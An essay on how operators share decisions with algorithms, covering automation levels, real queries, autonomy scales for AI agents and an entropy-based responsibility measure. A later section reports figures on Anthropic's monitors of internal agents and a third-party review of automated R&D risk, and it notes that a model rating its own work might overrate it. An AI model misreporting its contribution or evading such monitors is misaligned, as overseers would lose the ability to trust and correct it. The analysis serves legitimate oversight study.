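# Algorithms Between Tool and Agent, and the Operators Who Always or Never Follow Them

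## How an algorithm and a person share a decision

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer program recommends what to do in a case, and a person, called the operator, then decides whether to follow the recommendation. The recommendation may be a score, a flag, a ranking or a complete proposal.

Evidence about the arrangement comes from several fields. In medicine, software marks suspicious areas on a scan or suggests a treatment, and a clinician decides what happens to the patient. Judges ruling on bail or sentencing see a score for the defendant's risk of reoffending. Welfare offices use software to check eligibility, sort jobseekers and flag suspected fraud. Insurance claims staff see a program's proposal to pay or contest a claim. Retail managers receive suggested prices and order quantities for their shops. Software developers review code written by an AI system and either merge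 it into their product or send it back.

### The decision loop

A caseworker in a municipal office approves or refuses claims for benefits. Software checks each claim's details of income, rent and household against the city's records and recommends approving or refusing it. The caseworker looks at the recommendation, perhaps at the file as well, and decides. The claimant gets the money or a letter of refusal, and later an appeal or an audit may show that the decision was wrong. The order is always the same: data, algorithm, recommendation, operator, decision, outcome. It becomes a loop when somebody records the outcomes and uses them to correct the software.

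That last step can be missing. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use for this very job. Avola is a business rule engine: it applies the conditions of welfare law, which people have rewritten as explicit rules, so it does not learn from past cases. In its public register of algorithms the city insists that the caseworker has the final say. But when city staff filled in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, and came to the question about error metrics, they answered that errors happen but are too marginal to put a number on. Without a number, nobody can tell how often a caseworker ought to disagree with Avola. (De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment, and the wrongful refusals they discuss are hypothetical.)

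Other people have shaped the recommendation long before the operator sees it. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes the choices involved in building a decision-support system: which records to use, how many months of them to include, what to exclude as an outlier, and which method of analysis to apply. These choices can change the result. In an experiment Meyer cites, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds of the teams found a significant effect and the rest did not. So when a caseworker's screen shows "refuse", that recommendation depends on judgements made by people the caseworker has probably never met.

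Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, call these people analysts and keep the term "decision-maker" for whoever holds the power to decide. They also describe three components of a decision system. A moderator notices a question and frames it, a generator works out the possible answers, and a decider picks one. Each role can be filled by people, software or both. In the benefits office, the caseworker is only the decider. If the software offers "approve" and "refuse", few caseworkers will think of approving the claim for three months while the claimant looks for a missing payslip. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without having final approval.

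### Tool and agent

In ordinary usage, a tool informs a person's decision, while an agent chooses an action and carries it out itself. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) draws much the same distinction between chatbots, which need a person to prompt them, and agents, which it describes as assistants that require less supervision.

Michigan's unemployment agency ran an agent in this sense, though a far simpler one than the products now called agents. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the agency's system, MIDAS, handled fraud cases without any human involvement. It flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If no answer came, it charged them and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

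The caseworker's software only makes a recommendation, so it is a decision-support system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU institutions' own use of personal data, defines these in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as systems that provide recommendations without making the final decision. Many designs fall between the caseworker's software and MIDAS. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum, and engineers have long ranked systems by "levels of automation".

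### Two caseworkers with the same software

The EDPS's definition covers what the software does but not what its operator does, which can vary a great deal.

Suppose that two caseworkers, Marijke and Henk, sit in the same office with the same program. The same rule applies to both: the caseworker decides. Marijke accepts every recommendation. Henk never accepts one. He works from the file alone, and if his decision matches the screen, that is a coincidence. (Henk is not a contrarian. Someone who always did the opposite of a yes-or-no recommendation would depend on the software as completely as Marijke does.)

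A formula from *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a compact picture of the pair:

$$u^{\text{Exec}} = \alpha\,u^{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}$$

Here $u^{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI recommends, $u^{\text{Ref}}$ is what an independently validated process recommends, $u^{\text{Exec}}$ is what the organisation actually does, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula suits quantities. If the AI recommends ordering 100 units and the reference process 80, a weight of one half gives an order of 90. Nobody can half-approve a benefit claim, but the two ends of the scale still apply. Marijke works at $\alpha = 1$. Henk works at $\alpha = 0$, with his own unvalidated reading of the file in place of the reference process. In the formula, the organisation chooses the weight as a matter of policy, but in the benefits office each caseworker sets it, possibly without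 realising.

An override is a decision by the operator that departs from the recommendation. Marijke never overrides. Henk's overrides depend on how often he and the software would disagree, so if both are good at the job, he may override very little. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether human oversight is merely nominal. This is a sensible first check, but it could not be used to distinguish Henk from Marijke on a run of easy claims.

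Marijke and Henk have the same formal authority, meaning that the rules entitle them to make the decision. They also occupy the same place in the chain of causes. Both are "gates", the term Baum and Laux (2026) use in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* for a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any decision. A required click on "approve" is enough to make someone a gate.

Marijke's and Henk's cases differ in actual influence, meaning how much the outcome would change if the recommendation or the operator were different. If the recommendation on one claim changed from "approve" to "refuse" and the file stayed the same, Marijke's decision would change and Henk's would not. If a colleague with the same habit replaced Marijke, every claimant would get the same answer as before. If another caseworker who works from the file alone replaced Henk, some answers would probably change,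 because two people read a difficult file differently. Economists knew well before AI that the right to decide can differ from effective control over decisions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses Aghion and Tirole's terms for the two, formal authority and real authority. Software can gain real authority without anyone deliberately handing it over. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how users may start to defer to a system that is highly competent, or that they believe to be, until a hierarchy exists that no rule created.

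"Decision support" is therefore a poor description of how either Marijke or Henk works. Marijke makes no decision for the software to support. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent in effect to an automated one if the operator accepts output as valid mainly because a machine produced it, a habit known as automation bias. It borrows Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions swayed by a recommendation. Henk does make decisions, but the software doesn't support them.

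Marijke could reply that she compared her record with the software's, found that she was wrong more often, and concluded that she should stop interfering. That would be a judgement, and possibly a good one, but she would have made it only once, about the software in general. Each claimant would still get whatever the software recommended.

The way a job is set up can also push an operator towards one of these positions. Meyer asks whether a bank employee really makes the decision on a credit application if they see an algorithm's output but have no independent information about the applicant. He holds that a person needs information beyond the output to contribute anything meaningful. Without it, a conscientious clerk has little choice but to follow the algorithm, as Marijke does, since the alternative is to guess.

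Real offices come close to both extremes. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 data points, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports early statistics showing that clerks overrode the program in just under 1 case in 100. It attributes this low rate mainly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors. Although the program and the national rules were the same everywhere, the computer in effect made the decision in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a wider diagnosis. Clerks also had less formal authority than the option to refuse suggests, because the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, as the Berlin research institute HIIG notes.

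The closest parallel to Henk comes from medicine. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support which found that, on average, clinicians used the system on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. Not using the system is different from reading its advice and rejecting it, but the advice has equally little effect on the patient either way.

### False alarms, missed cases and the base rate

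Whether Marijke or Henk does more damage depends on the software's mistakes, which are of two kinds. Suppose the software looks for claims that do not meet the conditions. A false alarm is then a recommendation to refuse someone who qualifies, and a missed case is a recommendation to approve someone who does not. The base rate is the share of all claims that actually fail the conditions.

The base rate has a larger effect than most people expect. In an invented example, the software catches 80% of the claims that fail the conditions and wrongly flags 10% of the claims that meet them. It checks 1,000 claims in each of two offices, one where 5% of claims fail the conditions and one where half do.

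| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that fail the conditions | 50 | 500 |
| Correct recommendations to refuse | 40 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 95 | 50 |
| Share of refusal recommendations that are wrong | 70% | 11% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the first office, Marijke refuses 135 people, including 95 who were entitled to the money. In the second, she refuses 450, including 50 who were entitled to it. The table omits Henk's errors because they depend on how well he reads files. In the first office, he might approve all 95 wrongly flagged claimants, or he might approve half of them and most of the 40 whom the software flagged correctly.

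Adjusting the software is more likely to replace one kind of error with another than to reduce errors overall. Crootof and colleagues point out that a system tuned to catch more of its target cases will typically raise more false alarms too. A false alarm leaves an eligible family without money, while a missed case costs the government money. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* therefore records whether the state or the recipient bears the cost of false positives (false alarms) in each system it examines.

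### Why organisations keep a person in the loop

Removing the operator would save a lot of time. Meyer observes that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. Organisations keep the person anyway, and the reason they give most readily is accuracy. A person may catch plain errors or have information about the case that the software lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates a treatment's risk assuming blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will not accept one.

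Michigan offers some evidence that a human reviewer helps. An audit found that 93% of MIDAS's fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a reviewer took part. Even the lower figure is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The audit was also not an experiment, and the claims that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others. After a class action, the state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

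Accountability is another reason to involve a person. Somebody has to answer for a refusal, and Bellenguez and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot, because it lacks the autonomy, will and consciousness that responsibility requires. An organisation's rules may lend authority to a machine's output, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes, but responsibility remains with the people who set the system up, run it and oversee it. The law often requires a person's involvement too. Crootof and colleagues count over forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, and EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

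Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons in all for involving a person. A person may be there to take over when the system breaks down, to explain a decision, to protect the dignity of the people it affects, to slow the process down, or to preserve a job. They complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely specify which of these they want, so nobody can judge whether the person is serving the purpose. The city needs someone like Henk if it wants a second opinion on every claim, but if it only wants a name at the bottom of the letter, Marijke is enough and works much faster.

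## Why the line between tool and agent is gradual

The benefits office could turn its decision-support software into something close to MIDAS, Michigan's automated fraud system, through a series of small changes, each easy to defend, without buying a new program. Engineers drew up such a series decades before anyone sold AI agents.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of operating underwater machines remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces graduated levels of automation back to that scale. The table paraphrases the levels as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and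 explains what each level would mean for a benefit claim.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The caseworker works from the file alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every decision the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three that fit the claim best |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse", and the caseworker writes the letter |
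| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | A click on "confirm" sends the letter |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The letter goes out after five working days unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out at once, and the caseworker gets a daily list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The caseworker can ask for the list |
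| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The caseworker gets only the cases that the program selects for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No caseworker has any part in the claim |

The caseworker's current software is at level 4 or 5, depending on whether a click also sends the letter. Suppose the city moves up one level a year. Going from 4 to 5 saves the caseworker some typing. Going to 6 saves a click on each claim that nobody would have disputed, and going to 7 saves five days, which matters to a family waiting for money. MIDAS was at level 7 or higher.

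In the ordinary sense of the words, the software is clearly a tool at level 4 and clearly an agent at level 7. At level 5 it sends the letter only after a click. At level 6 it sends the letter without a click, but the caseworker has five days to stop it. People who know exactly how the program works could still disagree about whether to call it a tool or an agent at these two levels, and no further fact about the program would settle the disagreement. The line is gradual in this sense.

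The steps differ in size, though. If the caseworker is ill for a fortnight at level 5, claims pile up and nobody gets a refusal, whereas at level 6 the refusals go out anyway. The step from 8 to 9 makes almost no difference to the claimant.

### One scale, several dimensions

One difficulty is that the ten levels measure several things at once. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the caseworker sees. Level 6 changes the default from level 5 (what happens if the caseworker does nothing) and adds a time limit. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the caseworker finds out afterwards. A designer can change any of these without changing the others.

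Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens noticed another gap in the scale. It mostly covers choosing and acting, but a computer can also do the work that comes before them. Their model therefore gives each of four stages its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In one office, the software might fetch a claimant's wage records and add up the household's income, leaving the caseworker to decide and write the letter. In another, the caseworker might collect the records and do the sums by hand, after which the software picks the decision and posts the letter. Both offices have automated two of the four stages, but the second office's software looks far more like an agent and would score far higher on the 1978 scale.

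The early stages matter even to Henk, the caseworker who ignores every recommendation, because he works from a file that somebody or something has to put together. If the software highlights the payslips that its rules mark as important, he can still look at the others, but not if it filters them and shows him only three out of eight. He would then be relying heavily on software that he believes he is ignoring. Parasuraman and colleagues make the same distinction, since highlighting leaves the raw information visible and filtering may not.

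The number of options can also make a system more like a tool while its default makes it more like an agent, or the reverse. An office could show the caseworker five options and send out the top one if nobody has chosen by Friday. Another could show a single option and do nothing until somebody signs. The first caseworker has more choice, but only the second office can be sure that a person did something before the letter went out. The first design doesn't fit the 1978 scale, because its options put it at level 3 and its default puts it at level 6. Defaults can apply to the claimant too, as with the unanswered questionnaires in Michigan.

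How useful a right to object is depends on the time available to use it. If a caseworker has 420 letters to review in five working days, or 35 hours, that leaves five minutes for each, with no time for anything else. In a moving car, there can be almost no time at all. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) goes through the timing of a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, in theory ready to take over at any moment. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying them, as a vehicle and a bicycle among other things. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The driver had also been looking down, allegedly at a phone,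 for the last six seconds, so the late warning was not the only cause.

Finally, designs differ in how many steps the software takes between human choices. A benefit claim in the present system involves one recommendation and one decision. Suppose instead that the software could write to an employer, request a missing payslip, redo the calculation and draft the letter. It might take thirty actions for every click by the caseworker. If the caseworker clicks before the software acts, nobody yet knows what those actions will be, but if the click comes afterwards, some can't be undone because the employer already knows that the person has applied for benefits.

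### Counting the choices that matter

Chiodo and colleagues describe these designs formally using oracle machines, an idea from computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer it receives. Here the source is a person instead of the imaginary device used in the textbook version. The person need not answer correctly or even consistently. Chiodo and colleagues assume only that the developer can't know the answer in advance, and so has to build a program that can use any reasonable one.

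Some questions to the person make no difference to the result, so the definition that matters most is that of a "real query". A question is a real query if the program can continue in different ways depending on the answer, and if those ways do not all lead to the same set of possible results. Write $O(a)$ for the set of results that remain possible after answer $a$. Then

$$\text{the query is real} \iff O(a) \neq O(b) \text{ for some answers } a \text{ and } b.$$

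The person may also have an emergency stop, which ends the program with no result. That option does not count towards making a query real.

The definition yields three set-ups. In trivial monitoring, the program puts questions to a person but none is a real query, so the person can only let the process run or stop it. In an endpoint action, there is exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the final result. In an involved interaction, there is more than one real query, and the number may have no limit fixed in advance.

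Chiodo and colleagues illustrate all three with a route planner for a driver:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner displays one route, A. The driver can take it or ignore it. If the driver takes it, the result is A, and if not, there is no result. Only one result was ever possible, so there was no real query.
- **Endpoint action.** The planner displays four routes, labelled as the fastest, the most fuel-efficient, the most reliable and the one with regular fuel stations. Each answer leaves a different result, and the planning is over once the driver has chosen.
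- **Involved interaction.** The driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, what the driver needs to bring and whether anyone else is coming, and each answer can determine the next question. The outcome might be a route. It might also be advice to take the train, or to go on a different day, closer to the sibling's birthday.

The last version gives the driver influence over matters that the other two treat as settled, such as whether to drive at all.

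Even with exact definitions, some algorithms fall between tool and agent. Suppose the planner asks the driver twenty fixed yes-or-no questions and then displays a route. Because the questions are fixed, a programmer could replace this interaction with a single choice at the end, with one option for each of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. Mathematically the two designs are almost the same, but a driver could use only the first, because nobody can read a list of a million routes. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that there are many such intermediate types and deliberately leave them aside to study the simplest and the most complicated cases.

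In the benefits office, the caseworker's screen could show the same two buttons, "confirm" and "reject", whether the office has an endpoint action or trivial monitoring. By the definition, it has an endpoint action if "reject" lets the caseworker issue the opposite decision. If "reject" only holds back the software's letter, and no other decision can be issued, the office has trivial monitoring.

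The definition of a real query does not distinguish Marijke, who accepts every recommendation, from Henk. Both face the same real query, because the definition concerns what would happen if they answered differently, not how they actually answer. A real query makes influence possible, but we have to look at operators' decisions to measure whether they exercise it. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that a system can work differently in practice than its design suggests, and describe a German credit-scoring system that was designed as an endpoint action but worked as trivial monitoring.

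A question can also pass the test and still be worthless. Chiodo and colleagues mention a program that asks a person what 1 + 1 is, which the machine could work out itself. They also warn about programs that ignore a person's answer or do the opposite. By their definition, a question whose answer is ignored is not a real query, although an outsider might have to follow the whole computation to discover that. If the program does the opposite of what the person answers, the question does pass, because the answer still changes the result, though in the wrong direction.

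Counting real queries therefore gives at best a rough idea of how much control a person has. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, arguing that it gives the person more chances to catch mistakes and shows more of what the machine is doing. They concede that long exchanges tire people out and make it harder to say which answer caused a bad result. Their case rests mainly on theory and on accidents such as the Uber crash, and they did not run an experiment comparing the three set-ups. They class the Uber crash as trivial monitoring, a slightly awkward fit because it works only if grabbing the wheel counts as stopping the program. A driver who grabs the wheel in time can also steer the car somewhere the software would not have gone.

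### Scales for AI agents

Current AI agents can search the web, run code and edit documents in long sequences, and several groups have proposed new scales of autonomy for them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, notes that such a scale can be based on how well the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role or on the user's role.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their levels on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To show what changes from level to level, they keep the AI model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

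| Level | User's role | What happens with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research and checks its direction and references with the user | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
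| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the sources, the data and a report format | Supply passwords, and approve or reject certain actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than it usually does in this field. The level 5 user can only switch the system off, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring.

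The example supports Feng and colleagues' repeated claim that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to check with its user before each action, and a city could run even the most powerful model on the market at level 1. An unsupervised program that only runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy, even though it can do very little.

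However, the levels on different scales do not correspond. A caseworker who signs off every decision comes closest to an "approver", the second-highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels. On the 1978 scale, the same arrangement is level 5 out of ten. The same name can also mean different things. In a scale by Morris and colleagues that *Defining AI Agents* reproduces, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the work.

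Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent at level 1 might take all its instructions from a second agent. Low autonomy on this scale means that the agent depends on its user, which is human control only if the user is human.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic applied a scale of this kind to its own staff's work. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The levels, from the research organisation Epoch AI, run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February,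 and over 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes that level as finding a problem, working out what to do, testing a solution and deploying it without human involvement.

Those percentages warrant some caution because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July 2026, and that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. A model that overrates its own contribution could inflate the percentages, and nothing in the published numbers rules this out. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that having AI assess AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the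 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that independent evaluators inside the company will monitor such figures.

Even if every rating were right, the index would also not show how closely people supervise. It records who does most of the work, and "a person supervises" covers both a researcher who checks each result and one who glances at the last line. Some other figures from Anthropic give a better idea of how many steps can run between human choices. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. In August they made over a billion decisions. One monitoring system checked each action before it happened and blocked about 1 in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or 1 in 2,000, reached a person. Those 50 cases are only part of the human involvement, since people at Anthropic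 also set the agents' tasks and use their results. But nobody could review a billion decisions one at a time, as the caseworker is supposed to do with claims.

### Whether AI can be an agent at all

Some critics reject the idea of a gradient because they think tools and agents differ in kind. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) disputes the writer Yuval Harari's claim, made in a television interview, that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it. Because machines can't currently do these things, she considers AI a tool, however advanced. She rejects the word "collaborator" for the same reason. On the view she cites, collaboration requires partners of similar status who are capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility.

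Even if Margaryan is right about all of this, being a tool in her sense did not put anyone in control of what MIDAS did. MIDAS was always a tool by her definition, since it had no forethought or intentions and nobody would say that it reflected on its conduct. It still took money from people's wages without any person deciding the individual case.

Agency without control is also possible. The city could hire a retired judge to write an opinion on every claim and file the opinions unread. The judge would have every capacity on Margaryan's list but no effect on who gets the money. What sort of thing an adviser is and whose contribution would change the outcome are therefore separate questions, and the scales of automation answer only the second. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they accept that some people deny machines true intention and use "intention" loosely for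 whatever prompts an action.

Parts of Margaryan's own essay also suggest that the line is gradual. She writes that AI should remain firmly under human control and warns against becoming too dependent on it. Neither piece of advice would be necessary if tools were under control by definition. She also limits her claim about what machines can do to the present, and gives no test for when it would stop being true.

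The objection is stronger when applied to responsibility, which stays with people even if the software moves from level 5 to level 10. Margaryan is also right that words can obscure this. When a company announces that its model "leads" a quarter of its research, a reader may forget that people at the company decided how much work to hand over.

### Drawing a line on a gradient

A line can be useful even when the difference it marks is gradual. A voting age of 18 is easy to apply and most people accept it, even though nobody suddenly becomes wiser on their eighteenth birthday. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework* cites SAE J3016, a standard that divides driving automation into levels, as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

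Some points on the gradient also make better thresholds than others. One is the step from level 5 to level 6, because whether a letter can go out without a person releasing it is a yes-or-no question. Another is the step from no real queries to one. Both depend on the system's design, so an inspector could check them without knowing anything about the caseworkers.

However, a threshold based on design can be too easy to satisfy. Feng and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks have used the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a sign of high risk. Under a pass-or-fail test, an agent that earns money entirely alone counts as dangerous, but one that needs a user to click "approve" once does not. If users will readily give the approval, the two agents carry similar risks.

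To get around this, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The testers would first run the agent alone. If it fell short of a set success rate, they would let a user give approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached that rate. The least help it needed would determine its level. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent was given a new tool or moved to a new environment.

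This procedure has a weakness that Feng and colleagues don't discuss. They want to measure autonomy separately from capability, but an incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round, as would a competent one that insists on approval. The test would therefore rate the incompetent agent as less autonomous than it is, even though it is the kind of agent a regulator would want to catch.

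Even a threshold that everyone accepts may be hard to apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to non-public data from Anthropic when it examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July 2026 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but it could not be more definite. Outsiders can't easily check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

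The benefits office has an easier job because it could require a caseworker to release every refusal before it is sent, and an auditor could check compliance from the computer logs in an afternoon. This rule would have stopped MIDAS, but it would not affect Marijke, who releases every refusal the software recommends. To catch her, the city would need a threshold for how caseworkers respond to recommendations, and it can't get that from a description of the software.

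## How to measure who is really deciding

The city could instead look at what its caseworkers have done. Its computers record the recommendation and the decision for every past claim, and a measure from Tel Aviv University needs only those two entries. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) separates role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, how much a person contributes to what happens. Marijke and Henk have the same role responsibility. The measure covers only causal responsibility, so it does not settle who deserves blame. It is also an average over many cases, so it cannot show who decided a particular claim.

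### A score from 0 to 1

The measure rests on entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain something is. Suppose an outsider has to guess each of a caseworker's decisions. If the caseworker approves everyone, the outsider can't go wrong, and the entropy is 0. If the caseworker approves half the claims and refuses half in no obvious pattern, each guess is as hard as calling a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. In general, for a decision $X$ whose possible values $x$ occur with probabilities $p(x)$,

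$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

Now let the outsider see the recommendation, $Y$, before guessing. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, $H(X\mid Y)$. To find it, the outsider works out the entropy of the decisions separately for claims marked "approve" and claims marked "refuse", then averages the two figures, weighted by how common each recommendation is. For a choice between two actions, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the person's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty that is left:

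$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}.$$

(The paper's expansion of the numerator contains a misprint. The correct identity is $H(X\mid Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$, where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair.)

If the software recommends "approve" and "refuse" equally often, four kinds of caseworker get these scores:

| What the caseworker does | Decisions that match the recommendation | Score |
|---|---|---|
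| Always accepts | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts 95% and overrides the rest at random | 95% | 0.29 |
| Decides half each way, with no statistical connection to the recommendation | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

In the second row, the outsider knows that the caseworker will probably accept, but not which claims will be exceptions. The remaining uncertainty is $-(0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05) \approx 0.29$ bits, and $H(X)$ is 1 bit, so the score is 0.29. Overriding one claim in twenty therefore raises the score by much more than 0.05.

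The last row is the contrarian, who depends on the software as completely as Marijke does and gets the same score, 0. Someone who never follows the advice may therefore depend on it completely or ignore the screen. A manager who looked only at override rates would mistake the contrarian for the most independent person in the office.

The formula breaks down for a caseworker who approves everyone, since both entropies are 0 and the score is 0 divided by 0.

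### What students did with a red or green light

Douer and Meyer compared the scores people ought to have with the scores they get. They asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. On each trial, a rectangle representing an item appeared on a screen, and the student accepted or rejected it. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A small square at the top of the screen turned red if a classification system rated the item defective and green if intact.

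Every student made 100 decisions with each of two systems. The more accurate system caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of intact items, while the less accurate one caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%. Douer and Meyer also varied the students' own ability by making the two kinds of rectangle overlap more for half of the students. From these abilities they calculated the score a perfectly rational student would get with the light.

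| Student | System | Score with best use of the light | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students did rely more on the better system, as the model predicts. The large gap is in the second row, where weak inspectors had a strong system and kept far too much of the decision for themselves. On Douer and Meyer's scale for the ability to tell defects from intact items, these students scored 2.0 with the system's help, while the system alone scored 2.3. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, as Marijke does.

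In a second experiment, 30 more students, all with the harder rectangles, used two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart but had different thresholds. One threshold matched the students' own incentives. The other was set to let almost no defects through. It caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items, so a red light was right only 51% of the time. A rational student would take back most of the decision from this second system, scoring 73%, compared with 12% for the matching one. The students actually averaged 85% and 43%, so weak inspectors again relied too much on themselves.

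Across the six groups, actual and predicted scores had a correlation of 0.98. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because a correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise together and can stay high even if people predicted to score 12% score more than 40%. The students' ratings of their own contribution also tracked their actual scores closely (0.94), so they had a fair idea of how much they were deciding.

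These were students doing a simple task for small payments. The model also assumes that neither the person nor the system changes over time. A caseworker who started the year like Henk and ended it like Marijke would get a score in between, which would describe neither half of the year.

### Agreement is not deference

The measure has a more serious weakness, and Henk exposes it. Suppose half of all claims fail the conditions, and Henk and the software are each right about 90% of claims. Suppose too that the software is no more likely to be wrong on the claims that Henk gets wrong. Henk never looks at the screen. He and the software still agree whenever both are right (81% of claims) or both are wrong (1%), which makes 82%. His score is

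$$-(0.82\log_2 0.82 + 0.18\log_2 0.18) \approx 0.68.$$

Henk's score ought to be 1, because the recommendation has no effect on him. But the formula only measures whether his decisions and the recommendations go together, and they do because both depend on the facts of the claim. He would score 1 only if he decided so badly that his decisions were unrelated to the software's, for example by tossing a coin.

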